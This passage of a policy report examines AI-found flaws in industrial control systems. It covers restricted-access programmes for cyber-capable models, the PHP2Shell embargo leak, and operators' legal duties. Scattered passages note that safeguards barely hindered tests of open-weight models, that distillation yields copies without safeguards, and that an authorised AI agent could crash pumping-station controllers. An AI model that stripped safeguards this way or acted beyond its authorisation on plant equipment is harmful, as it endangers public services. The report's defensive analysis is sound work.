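| Permitted work | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Authorised test attacks, developing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
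| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. Anthropic reviews new applications for that level together with the US government, and running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify. Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most operators. All three access levels include the Mythos models and forbid causing physical damage, but they differ in which requests Anthropic's filters block.

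OpenAI checks identities in a similar way. Under the rules it published in May, ordinary users of GPT-5.5 got standard filters, while vetted defenders got fewer refusals for work such as reviewing code and testing patches. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised test attacks. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly trained to refuse less and was not expected to be much more capable. OpenAI meant the model for defenders of critical infrastructure, but the partners it named were IT companies such as Cisco, Intel and SentinelOne.

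### Time to repair first

The Frontier Model Forum told Congress in June that one of the best responses to AI-assisted attacks is to let defenders use the new abilities first. At the time, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards.

Restricting the tools to members of the programme can also protect people outside it. If a manufacturer finds and patches a flaw in its controllers, the patch is available to every customer, including the small waterworks. The case for restriction is therefore strongest if the members include equipment manufacturers. Outsiders cannot check whether they do while most of the membership list is secret.

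Limiting access may also slow the copying of models. The forum warns that rivals can train their own models on a stronger model's answers. The copy gains much of the stronger model's ability without its safeguards. Rivals cannot do this with a model they cannot query, although they can still learn something from a filtered public version.

### Who is left out

Small water and energy operators have the most obvious complaint. The forum's own testimony describes them as particularly exposed, because attackers who once ignored them will find them worth attacking as automation makes attacks cheaper. Yet a programme that looks for organisations whose failure would affect 100 million people is unlikely to choose a town's waterworks.

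Anthropic has partly answered this complaint by offering Defense Access to infrastructure operators, and it decides on applications in about two days. A utility without security staff would still struggle to use it. Applicants have to replace their access keys at least every seven days and follow stricter login rules from 15 December, and someone has to understand what the model finds.

Such a utility could more realistically get help from a specialist. Security firms can apply to use Claude on behalf of clients, who receive only the finished work. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already begun to offer the model's abilities through security companies in August. The utility would still have to pay for the service.

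Nozomi Networks complained in June that organisations with long experience of industrial systems appeared to be missing from Glasswing. It argued that whoever finds a flaw in a safety system also has to know what the plant can do about it, and doubted that a larger group of IT companies would know. Dragos's membership partly answers this objection. Nozomi sells the expertise it thinks is missing and asked to be included, but its point about fixing flaws is sound.

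Others object to private companies deciding who gets protection. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It also notes that selective access appeals to the companies commercially because they can sell powerful models while keeping the most dangerous abilities from attackers. OpenAI argues that advanced defensive tools should not be concentrated in a few hands, although it vets its users.

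Anthropic accepts that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will probably need such tools. In June it said that it did not have safeguards precise enough for general release of Mythos-level abilities and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. It has also suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing. Under the October rules Anthropic still makes the decisions, with the US government involved at the highest level.

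Governments can also take access away. On 12 June the White House barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5. In response, Anthropic switched both off for everyone, which frustrated customers across the security industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Fatimah (2026) reports in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that two weeks later the government let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 American organisations.

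This is awkward for industrial equipment because Siemens, Schneider Electric and WAGO are European. If any of them had been using Mythos 5 to search its firmware for flaws, it would have had to stop, and American waterworks that use its controllers would have been less well protected. A manufacturer that depends on AI to find flaws should be able to switch to another model.

### How long the head start lasts

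In July 2026 AISI compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with older models that their developers keep private. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the open-weight models' lag behind the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

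The lag matters because no company can withdraw an open-weight model after release, and safeguards barely hindered AISI's own tests. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek, though DeepSeek made less progress.

For a plant, the useful comparison is between this lag and the time it takes to get a patch onto its controllers. Suppose a manufacturer gets a new model on its first day, finds a flaw at once and takes 90 days to produce a patch. The regional water company in the earlier example then tests the patch for 30 days and waits up to 180 days for an outage. It finishes between 120 and 300 days after the search began. Counting 30 days to a month, its chance of finishing before an open-weight model catches up is:

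| Lag of open-weight models | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|
| 4 months | None |
| 6 months | One in three |
| 7 months | One in two |
| 10 months | Certain |

The company would have had at least a one-in-three chance with the lag of 2025, but its chance is one in two at best with the lag of July 2026. Its chance would improve a good deal if the manufacturer took 30 days to produce the patch instead of 90, to one in three with a four-month lag and five in six with a seven-month lag.

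The calculation favors defenders by assuming that the manufacturer finds the flaw on the first day. It also favors attackers by ignoring that they would still have to find the same flaw, probably without source code, and build an exploit that works on the controller. AISI adds that its estimate cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If they did so with the same lag, the head start that began with Mythos Preview ended between August and November 2026.

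Restriction therefore gives manufacturers time to write patches but leaves many plants too little time to install them. In four months, however, a plant can take its controllers off the internet and isolate them from the office network. The plant can start this work before anyone has found a particular flaw.

### Coordinated disclosure in bulk

Researchers who find a flaw in someone else's product usually practise coordinated disclosure. They tell the manufacturer privately and publish the flaw once a patch is ready or a deadline, often 90 days, has passed. Until then, everyone involved keeps the flaw secret under an agreement called an embargo.

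Disclosure arrangements can be very informal. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises volunteers to acknowledge a report quickly and promise only dates they can meet. The maintainer and the reporter have to agree on a publication date themselves, because the private reporting form on GitHub, a site where many projects keep their code, has no field for one.

AI can produce vulnerability reports much faster than volunteer maintainers can answer them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a "firehose" of findings that maintainers must sort into real flaws and plausible mistakes. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme pays security engineers to help them. The programme's rules, published in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, require the engineers to do this sorting before a report reaches the maintainer.

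Industrial manufacturers should expect reports of this kind too. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that its AI agents find in commercial software as well as open-source code. A controller manufacturer has paid staff, but it may have to test each patch on every hardware version. If it received 20 reports on the same day and could finish five patches a month, it would have 15 ready by a 90-day deadline. The researchers would then have to extend the deadline or publish five unpatched flaws.

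Researchers could avoid this by reporting the most dangerous flaws first and setting later deadlines for the rest, but somebody else could run the same search and find the flaws still in the queue. Checking reports before sending them is a safer way to reduce the manufacturer's work, because it removes false reports without delaying the repair of real flaws. Anthropic also announced a $35 million fund in August to support open-source repair, but it consists of Claude credits, which will not pay for a maintainer's time.

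The public catalogues are under strain as well. The main one, CVE, gives each published flaw an identifier, and NIST's database adds details such as a severity score. Now that NIST scores fewer flaws, operators may have to assess more of them without its help.

The main industrial advisories have not yet seen a surge in vulnerabilities. *ICS Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the advisories Siemens and Schneider Electric published in November covered nearly a dozen vulnerabilities between them. This is weak evidence that AI has found few flaws in their products, because the count excludes any flaws still under embargo.

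### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A case from outside industrial control systems shows how an embargo can fail. Roughly 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. In 2026, security researchers using AI found that two flaws in PHP, together called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in.

An outside audit had found one of the flaws in 2024. The PHP team knew of no way to use it to take over a server, and every possible fix risked breaking other software or slowing it down. Work on a patch stopped and restarted for months (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*).

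On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported that the problem was exploitable. According to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026), Calif was working through Patch the Planet, which gave open-source projects access to OpenAI's restricted models. Another security firm, Wiz, sent its own report on 24 August. OpenAI independently traced the problem to the same cause and described further ways to attack it on 18 September.

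The group planned to release the patch on 22 October. On 20 October the flaws' CVE identifiers leaked and people began hunting for the flaws, so the PHP team moved the release to 21 October. Calif then published a video of its exploit by mistake. On the 21st, more than six hours before the new release time, the software distributor Chainguard published packages containing the patch, which it had received in confidence. Anyone could now study the patch for clues to the flaws, while most PHP users were still waiting for it.

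Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision by saying that attackers were already exploiting the flaws. The PHP Foundation replied that it had found no working public exploit. Both may be right, since an attacker can keep an exploit private. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports attempts from 17 October, before the identifiers leaked.

Lorenc also said that his team had found the same flaws overnight with a leading AI model, after hearing only that a PHP bug was coming. He had an interest in saying so, because it implies that secrecy offered little protection by the time his company broke the embargo. But the independent discoveries by Calif, Wiz and OpenAI within six weeks make his account more believable.

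Katie Moussouris, who helped coordinate the disclosure of a major internet flaw in 2008, thinks such leaks are hard to avoid. She argues in *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026) that each additional finder makes a leak more likely, and that the research community has become too large for a polite request for silence to work. In 2008 the details leaked 13 days after the patches came out, whereas in 2026 details leaked before the patches were released.

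Governments took many websites offline as a precaution, including more than 30 services in Britain, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026). Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that the feared wave of attacks had largely failed to appear by the end of October. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. The absence of that wave does not answer her question, because the shutdowns and the rush to install patches may have prevented it.

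### What carries over to industrial equipment

*Industrial Vendors Check Products for PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by 26 October, Siemens, Schneider Electric, ABB and other industrial vendors had confirmed that some of their products contained the flaws. PHP also runs the web pages through which people manage cameras, routers and building controls. *PHP2Shell* (Knake, 2026) points out that the owners of these devices cannot install PHP's own patch and have to wait for the manufacturer to provide one.

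The flaws also affected several WAGO controllers. CERT@VDE's *WAGO* (2026), an advisory from a German body that coordinates disclosure for industrial manufacturers, appeared on 2 November, 12 days after PHP's patch. The details had been public for nearly two weeks by then, and plants using these controllers still had to do their own testing and wait for their next outage before installing a fix.

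However, the advisory applies only to controllers with their built-in web server switched on. A plant that doesn't need the web server can turn it off, and the controller will keep running the pump. Many website owners had to take their whole service offline. A compensating control may therefore disrupt a plant less than it disrupted a government website, provided that somebody at the plant reads the advisory.

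The PHP team had some reason to think the 2024 flaw was hard to exploit, but two years later it no longer was. An operator that leaves a controller unpatched because a flaw seems hard to exploit should review that decision whenever AI models improve markedly, or isolate the controller so that it matters less whether the flaw can be exploited.

PHP is a poor guide to how quickly news of a flaw in industrial firmware would leak. Anyone can read PHP's source code, and several teams were searching it at once. Fewer people can search a manufacturer's closed firmware, so an embargo there might last longer. But the PHP embargo leaked after only 70 days, while the foundation's security staff were treating the repair as their top priority. Keeping a flaw secret until the water company in the example had installed its patch could take 300 days.

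Embargoes on industrial flaws should therefore end when the manufacturer has a patch and clear advice on isolating the device. When the flaw is in a shared component such as PHP, the finders should also warn the manufacturers that build it into critical equipment, so that their patches are ready sooner. Every manufacturer told could leak the secret, so the finders have to tell only a few, and there are too many operators to tell. A coordinator could instead ask operators to be ready on a certain day to disconnect devices that have web pages, which would reveal much less than naming the component.

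### When no patch will come

An embargo has no natural end if nobody is going to fix the product. PHP's developers wrote patches only for version 8.2 and later. One scan found about 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of which reported older versions that no longer get updates. Greig cites an estimate by Cisco's researchers that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a patch.

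If someone finds a flaw in an old controller and keeps it secret, the owner has no particular reason to isolate or replace the device, and an attacker with a capable model may find the flaw anyway. If the finder publishes it, attackers can use it for as long as the device stays in service.

Publishing a flaw is usually better than withholding it, because owners can't protect their devices from flaws they don't know about. The finder should describe which devices are affected and how to protect them, but leave out the exploit. This will delay attackers less than it used to, since they can use AI models to write exploits from published descriptions, so the finder should also give owners some time to isolate their devices before publication.

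That is difficult for the many internet-exposed controllers whose owners only the telephone companies can identify. Before publication, the finder or a national agency could ask those companies to pass a warning to the affected customers. The companies know who pays for each connection, even if they do not know what equipment uses it.

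## Legal duties of operators and manufacturers

The law requires many manufacturers and operators to manage security risks and report some attacks. Coordinated disclosure is mostly a matter of custom, and joining an AI company's access programme is voluntary. The main rules treat a flaw the same way whether an AI model or a person found it. Legal duties depend more on who owns the equipment, how large the operator is, when the manufacturer sold the device, and whether anybody has attacked it.

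| Rule | Who it concerns | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers | Reporting duty in force since 11 September 2026, product requirements due on 11 December 2027 |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Medium-sized and large operators in listed sectors | In force through national laws |
| US electricity reliability standards | Companies that run the high-voltage grid and larger power stations | In force |
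| US Safe Drinking Water Act | Water systems serving more than 3,300 people | In force, but requires only assessments and plans |
| US incident-reporting law (CIRCIA) | Operators in critical sectors | Awaiting a final rule |
| US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Anyone who shares threat information | In force until 11 December 2026 |
| UK NIS Regulations 2018 | Larger operators of essential services | In force |
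| IEC 62443 | Operators, integrators and manufacturers | Voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it |

### Manufacturers in the European Union

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that connects to a network, including PLCs, operator displays and firewalls. The European Union's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024) requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that a malicious actor is known to have used, when they become aware of them in their products. Manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security.

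According to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a vulnerability is being actively exploited and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a patch or other remedy becomes available, so the reporting rule sets no deadline for the patch itself.

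Article 14 does not limit the reporting duty to attacks in Europe. If someone exploited a firmware flaw in a Siemens controller at an American waterworks, Siemens would probably have to report it in the EU, provided it sold the same product there. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, so the law could shorten the waits Dragos described, in which a public warning took more than 90 days.

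The reporting duty in Article 14 of the EU Cyber Resilience Act does not cover most flaws that AI finds. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law, a manufacturer that discovers and patches a flaw before anyone exploits it has nothing to report. This limit is sensible, because a central register of every unpatched flaw would be very valuable to attackers. The guide's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) already calls the smaller register of exploited flaws "an extraordinary target". National response teams normally pass each report on to other EU countries where the product is on sale, but may delay this in exceptional circumstances.

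The law only partly protects old equipment. The reporting duty covers products already on the market, as the software industry group SAFECode notes. It continues even after the manufacturer stops supporting a product, according to *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. But the manufacturer does not have to search its old products for flaws, and it must fix flaws only during the support period.

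The Act's rules on how manufacturers build and maintain products apply from December 2027. New products will need secure default settings and free security updates, normally for at least five years, or longer if customers can expect to use the product for longer. Devices sold before that date are exempt unless somebody substantially modifies them, and identical spare parts are also exempt. A controller that a waterworks bought in 2026 could therefore run until 2041 without the Act requiring its manufacturer to patch it.

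AI may gradually raise the legal standard for newer products. Manufacturers will have to test their products' security effectively and regularly, and will be barred from selling them with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Once an AI search of the source code costs a few dollars, a manufacturer that never ran one will find it harder to argue that its testing was effective.

### Operators in the European Union and the United Kingdom

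The NIS2 Directive sets duties for operators in energy, water, transport, chemicals, food and some other kinds of manufacturing. It generally applies from about 50 employees or €10 million in annual turnover, so it leaves out many small utilities. Operators must manage risks to their systems, including those from suppliers, and plan how to keep the service running. They must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, send a notification within 72 hours and submit a final report a month later. Many member states missed the October 2024 deadline for putting the directive into national law, and details still differ between countries.

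NIS2 applies to an operator's systems regardless of their age. Security measures must reflect both the state of the art and the cost of implementation. An operator can therefore defend leaving an old controller unpatched if it has isolated the device, but would struggle to defend doing nothing. The directive does not require operators to search for flaws with AI, but an operator that finds a serious flaw this way will find it hard to claim later that it did not know of the risk.

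An operator's own AI agent could trigger the reporting duty. NIS2 defines an incident by its effect on data or services and does not require malicious intent. If an authorised agent crashed the controllers at several pumping stations and the supply failed, the operator would probably have to report the failure.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. An introductory passage in the Act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, so an agent that only looks for flaws would normally not be classed as high-risk, even though it could stop a pump by mistake.

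In Britain, the NIS Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services to take proportionate security measures and report serious disruptions within 72 hours. Fines can reach £17 million. The regulations cover drinking water suppliers that serve at least 200,000 people. Regulators assess operators with the National Cyber Security Centre's Cyber Assessment Framework, which has included more on AI-related risks since 2025. Like NIS2, the regulations cover old equipment but set no deadline for patching it.

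The British government introduced a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to widen these rules. As introduced, it would cover more of the companies that supply and manage operators' technology, and it would add a requirement to make an initial incident report within 24 hours. It would also make some incidents reportable before they disrupt a service, such as when an intruder has reached a control network but has not yet acted. Most of the bill's duties need further regulations before they become binding.

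Britain has no equivalent of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act for industrial controllers. Its ban on default passwords, in force since April 2024, applies to consumer products. British plants may still benefit from the EU law, because a manufacturer is unlikely to build a less secure version of a controller just for Britain.

### Electricity and water in the United States

American electricity companies have the most detailed duties. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-funded body, writes mandatory security standards. A federal commission approves them and can fine companies more than $1 million per violation per day. The standards exclude local distribution, although the first cyberattack to cause a blackout, in Ukraine in 2015, hit distribution companies. Smaller sites on the high-voltage grid have lighter duties.

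For more important systems, a company must check for new security patches at least once every 35 days. It then has 35 days to install each relevant patch or write a dated plan for reducing the risk. The rule doesn't limit how long the plan can run, but a designated senior manager or a delegate must approve any extension. The option to write a plan suits a power station that can install patches only during an outage, but it also lets a company comply for a long time without installing the patch.

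The 35-day periods depend on the release of a patch, so they do not cover a zero-day that an AI model has just found. A separate rule is more useful because it requires companies to assess the vulnerabilities of these systems at least every 15 months and plan how to deal with what they find, whether or not a patch exists. Findings from any AI used in the assessment belong in the plan. The standards also cover old devices, but some requirements apply only as far as the device can meet them. The access rules are written for human users and require training and background checks, which do not fit an AI agent working through an employee's account.

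Federal law requires much less of water utilities. Systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including those to computer systems, and prepare an emergency plan every five years. They must certify to the EPA that they have done so but do not have to submit the assessment. The EPA cannot use this law to make a utility change a default password or isolate a controller.

The EPA tried to work around this in March 2023 by telling states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, with support from water industry associations, and a federal appeals court suspended the policy. The EPA withdrew it that October. Some states have their own rules, but most small waterworks have no federal duty to replace old equipment, look for flaws or control an AI agent.

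### Reporting attacks and sharing warnings in the United States

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require covered operators to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours once its final rule takes effect. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule and that the White House was still reviewing it on 10 November 2026. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

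Companies complain mainly about duplicate work. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, from a consultancy, notes that a utility may have to report the same incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that officials had paid "a lot of attention" to fitting the rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Companies cannot yet check the result because the government has not published the draft final rule, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026).

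CISA's 2024 proposal would have covered water systems serving more than 3,300 people. If the final rule keeps that threshold, it will exclude roughly 40,000 of the 49,500 community systems, apart from those that qualify on other grounds. This would reduce paperwork for small utilities but leave a large gap in the records of attacks like those of July 2026.

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) covers incidents, so operators would not have to report an AI model's discovery of a flaw, however old or dangerous the equipment. Incident reports would still help show whether AI-driven discovery matters, because Congress wanted them to describe the vulnerabilities attackers used. The Act excludes good-faith activity that an operator has requested, so an authorised AI test that went wrong would probably not count as an incident, although it might under the EU's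 NIS2 Directive.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 makes sharing threat information voluntary and protects companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share it in the way the law sets out. The law's definition of threat information includes security vulnerabilities, so a utility that used AI to find a flaw in an old controller could warn other utilities with some legal protection.

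That protection expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. Industry groups want to extend it through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Three dozen business groups have told Congress that AI makes renewal urgent (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists on adding a provision about speech to any long-term renewal (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

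CISA 2015 already lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown. In *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026), Doc McConnell of Finite State calls repeated short renewals "counterproductive". Company lawyers may hesitate to approve a sharing arrangement if they do not know whether its legal protection will last the month. A lapse would matter most for flaws that are never patched, because a warning is the only help other owners will receive.

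### The IEC 62443 standard

IEC 62443 is an international family of standards for industrial control system security. It sets separate duties for operators, system integrators and manufacturers. Operators divide a plant into zones and control the connections between them. Manufacturers follow a secure development process that includes handling reports of flaws. The standards become binding when a regulator adopts them or a buyer writes them into a contract. European standards bodies are adapting parts of them to support the Cyber Resilience Act.

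The standard deals fairly well with legacy equipment, because an operator can put an old controller in a protected zone and use compensating controls for the features it lacks. A manufacturer's development process must also handle a credible report from an AI agent like any other. But a controller's certificate describes the product or process as assessed, and AI may find a flaw soon afterward.

AI creates a more basic problem for the standard's four security levels, which depend partly on the attacker's skill. Level 2 is meant to protect against attackers with simple means and general skills, and level 3 against attackers who know industrial control systems. In PLCBench, AI agents worked out how to manipulate several real controllers without expert guidance. A plant that chose level 2 because it expected only unskilled attackers may therefore, without any change to the plant itself, now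 need level 3 protection.

### The dispute over binding deadlines

Booz Allen wants CISA and the agencies responsible for each sector to set minimum performance standards with enforceable deadlines. Operators would have to take part in regular exercises against current AI tools, with independent checks and deadlines for fixing serious weaknesses. To pass, an operator would have to contain an intruder and keep its service running. Executives would be accountable for the results, and the government would update the requirements as models improved.

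The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry body whose founders include Claroty, Forescout and Nozomi Networks, puts more emphasis on helping operators meet such demands. Its November 2026 paper, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The paper's 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration aim to strengthen basic security, make it easier to use AI for defence in plants, and help operators keep working during an attack. The IT Nerd reports that they include stronger requirements for manufacturers to build secure products, protection for unpatchable equipment, and money for operators that cannot afford better security. The coalition also wants AI developers, government agencies and operators to work together more closely.

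In October the coalition had asked CISA for a binding directive on the government's own operational technology. Federal civilian agencies use more than 8,000 buildings, including laboratories and hospitals. Greig (2026) reports in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* that the directive would cover inventories, network separation, remote access and recovery. It would not bind private companies or local utilities, but the coalition hopes they would treat it as a model.

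Federal agencies were required to finish inventories of their connected equipment by September 2024, but the Government Accountability Office found that only 7 of the 22 it reviewed had fully done so. This is the coalition's best evidence that guidance is not enough and a directive is needed, but it also shows that a requirement with a deadline does not ensure compliance. A new deadline would need inspections, money and consequences for missing it to work better.

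Cost is the strongest objection to setting the same deadlines for every operator. Suppose compliance cost a water utility $30,000 a year. A city with 100,000 households would pay 30 cents per household, while a village with 200 would pay $150. The larger utility would probably face higher costs in practice, but not 500 times higher. Without a subsidy, the village might have to delay replacing a pipe or improving its water treatment, which could harm more people than the cyberattack that compliance was meant to prevent.

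Exempting small operators would spare them the expense but leave some of the easiest targets exposed. A better compromise would require every operator to take a few cheap measures, such as taking controllers off the public internet and changing default passwords, and require only larger operators to run exercises against AI tools. Contractors that manage equipment for many small utilities could share the duty, which would let one contractor correct the same weakness at dozens of sites.

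Some critics also fear that plants would comply with rules without becoming more secure. A rigid rule could lead a plant to spend its budget on what inspectors check while leaving a more dangerous connection open. John Strand considers the coalition's recommendations good but 15 or 20 years late, and objects that such advice often ignores conditions in old plants. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, the US government issued detailed security directives for pipelines, then revised them in 2022 to specify results and give companies more choice in how to achieve them.

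Booz Allen's exercises partly address this criticism, because an operator cannot pass them just by writing a plan. They would still need careful design, because an exercise on a live plant could cause an outage, and one on a copy of the plant could miss a forgotten modem in the real one.

No published study seems to compare attacks on similar plants with and without binding rules. The July 2026 attacks hit the water sector, where federal powers are weak, but they did so partly because many of its controllers were exposed and easy to find. The attacks are a good reason to require operators to close exposed connections, but a weaker reason to adopt a large new set of rules.

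### Decisions for an operator's board

Without waiting for new laws, a board (in a small town, perhaps the council) can decide who may authorise AI testing, who may leave a flaw unrepaired, and what suppliers must promise. NIS2 requires the management of covered companies to approve and oversee security measures, and managers can be liable for failures. American waterworks have no comparable federal rule, so security can end up being the responsibility of neither the people who run the computers nor the people who run the pumps. Michael Garcia of the coalition told Greig that systems go unsecured when no one takes ownership of them.

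AI testing should need approval from both the head of security and the manager responsible for the physical process, and either should be able to stop it. The decision requires the security team's knowledge of what an agent might do on a network and the plant manager's knowledge of what happens if a controller fails. Their written permission should name the equipment, the model, the hours, the data the model may see and the person monitoring the test. The board should reserve approval of any test on a working plant for itself or the chief executive.

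The permission also has a legal purpose, because unauthorised access to a computer can be a crime in the United States and Britain. A waterworks can allow tests on its own controller, but not on a contractor's remote-access server or a telephone company's network. If an AI agent might reach those systems, the waterworks needs their owners' consent or a barrier that keeps the agent out.

The decision to leave a flaw unrepaired should belong to someone who can pay to fix it. An engineer may know that a chlorine controller is dangerous but have no budget to replace it, so the engineer's sign-off would only document the problem. The board should decide when a flaw could injure people or cut off service to a large area. It should see the possible physical effect, the compensating control, evidence that the control works, and the cost of replacement. A named manager can decide less serious cases,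 much as the electricity standards require.

Each acceptance should expire within a year, perhaps at the next planned outage. The manager should review it sooner if attackers begin using the flaw or AI models improve markedly.

Supplier contracts can give an operator rights that the law does not. A contract for a new controller and its maintenance should cover at least these points:

- The manufacturer tells the operator within 24 hours when it learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the product, and says how to reduce the risk before a patch is ready.
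- The manufacturer supplies security patches for the controller's expected working life, not just for the warranty period, and gives several years' notice if support will end.
- The operator may test its own equipment, including with AI, and report flaws without losing support or breaking the software licence.
- The manufacturer lists the software components in the product, so that the operator can check whether a newly published flaw affects it.
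- Contractors record every modem and remote connection they install, use separate passwords for each customer, and remove their access when the work ends.
- No supplier connects an AI agent to the plant, or gives a model the plant's control logic or network diagrams, without written permission.

The first point largely copies the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to inform users. European buyers already have that protection, but an American utility may want a contract term it can enforce. The promise of long support matters to both European and American buyers, particularly for equipment bought before December 2027.

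A village waterworks has little power to negotiate with a multinational manufacturer. It can get better terms by buying through a state programme or together with other utilities, and by asking before it chooses a product, when the manufacturer still wants the sale. For equipment already installed, the best time to ask is usually the next maintenance renewal. The contractor's duties will often be easier to change than the manufacturer's, and the contractor can provide a list of its modems with little effort.
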